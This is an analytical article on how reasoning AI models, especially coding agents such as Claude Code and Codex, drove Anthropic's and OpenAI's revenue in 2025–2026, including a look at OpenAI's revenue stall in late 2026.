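Businesses that buy tokens for programming are where reasoning has most clearly turned into revenue. Anthropic's figures show it best, because the company earns little from the general public and now publishes its accounts:

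| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | – |
| October to December 2025 | about $2.0 billion | about 45% |
| January to March 2026 | about $4.7 billion | about 130% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's annualized revenue from the latest quarter is $68 billion, well above OpenAI's $50 billion. The two numbers aren't fully comparable. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that Anthropic counts the full price of what partners sell for it, while some rivals count only what they keep. This matters because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

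In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $13.06 billion from customers who pay by use and $3.22 billion from subscriptions, some of which were also sold to businesses. The number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the 12 months to September. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many people use Claude each week, and it counts the cost of computing for free users as a marketing expense.

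Most observers credit Claude Code with Anthropic's revenue growth. SiliconANGLE (2026) named it as one of the main contributors when the company's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May, more than triple the February figure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each business user who doesn't write code with Claude. The top 5% of Claude Code users spend about 20 times as much, or up to about $1,500 a month.

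Direct sales of Claude Code were running at $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investment page that may not be very reliable. Anthropic's annualized revenue that month was at most about $16 billion, so Claude Code's share was around a sixth or somewhat more. This excludes revenue from other companies that buy Claude to run their own programming tools.

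Programming suits reasoning models because its steps build on one another and tests can check the result. An agent also has a kind of grounding that a chatbot lacks. It reads the project's files and runs the code, so its mistakes usually produce error messages that it can read. Customers can see whether the program works without trusting the model.

The dates suggest that reasoning alone was not enough, however. Anthropic released its first reasoning model and Claude Code on the same day in February 2025. Programmers already liked its earlier models, which didn't reason, and quarterly revenue was still only $1.4 billion that autumn. The big jump in revenue came in the first half of 2026. By then the models could finish long tasks, and businesses had had a year to learn how to use them. Reasoning was probably necessary, but it took a lot more work to turn it into something companies would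 pay so much for.

OpenAI's business customers have moved in the same direction. In June 2026 Codex, its programming agent, produced 64% of these customers' output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. An agent writes far more tokens per request than a chatbot does, so this figure doesn't measure Codex's share of the work or the money. Use has also become more uneven. The tenth of firms that use AI most generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January.

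Lawyers, recruiters and salespeople have also begun to use Codex. Between February and June, the number of weekly users grew 108-fold in legal departments and fivefold among engineers. The legal figure is so high mainly because few lawyers were using Codex in February. Writing is still the most common use of ordinary workplace ChatGPT.

None of this appears in OpenAI's data on ChatGPT's individual users. According to *Signals individual data* (2026), the data excludes business accounts and Codex, so it probably understates technical work. Consumer data alone is therefore a poor basis for judging the value of reasoning, because it omits the customers who pay most for it.

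### The stall in late 2026

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That implies the company had expected a little over $60 billion. Yet over much the same period, ChatGPT was gaining users faster than at any time since the spring of 2025.

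The Journal's sources partly blamed the flat revenue on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Several early testers disliked the model, and one recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so its reception can't explain the flat revenue in October or the first half of November. At most, it may have prevented a recovery that the company was counting on.

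Competition is a better explanation for the whole period. Anthropic was well established among business customers, and its filing shows that lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic's growth also slowed, although it was still 47% in a quarter. OpenAI told Fortune that its business revenue had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising was growing rapidly. If so, either another part of OpenAI's revenue was shrinking by the autumn or the business growth stopped soon after the quarter ended.

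These numbers are also less reliable than they look. A company can calculate annualized revenue from a quarter, a month or even one good day, and OpenAI declined to say how it calculates its own. Two months of flat figures from anonymous sources may turn out to be a temporary pause in growth.

If the testers' complaints did reduce OpenAI's sales, that would fit what the coding market suggests about reasoning. GPT-6.2 and its main competitors all reason, so by November 2026 reasoning alone no longer gave a programmer grounds to choose one over another. The choice depended on which model did the job better and what it cost, and a business that pays by the token can switch within days.
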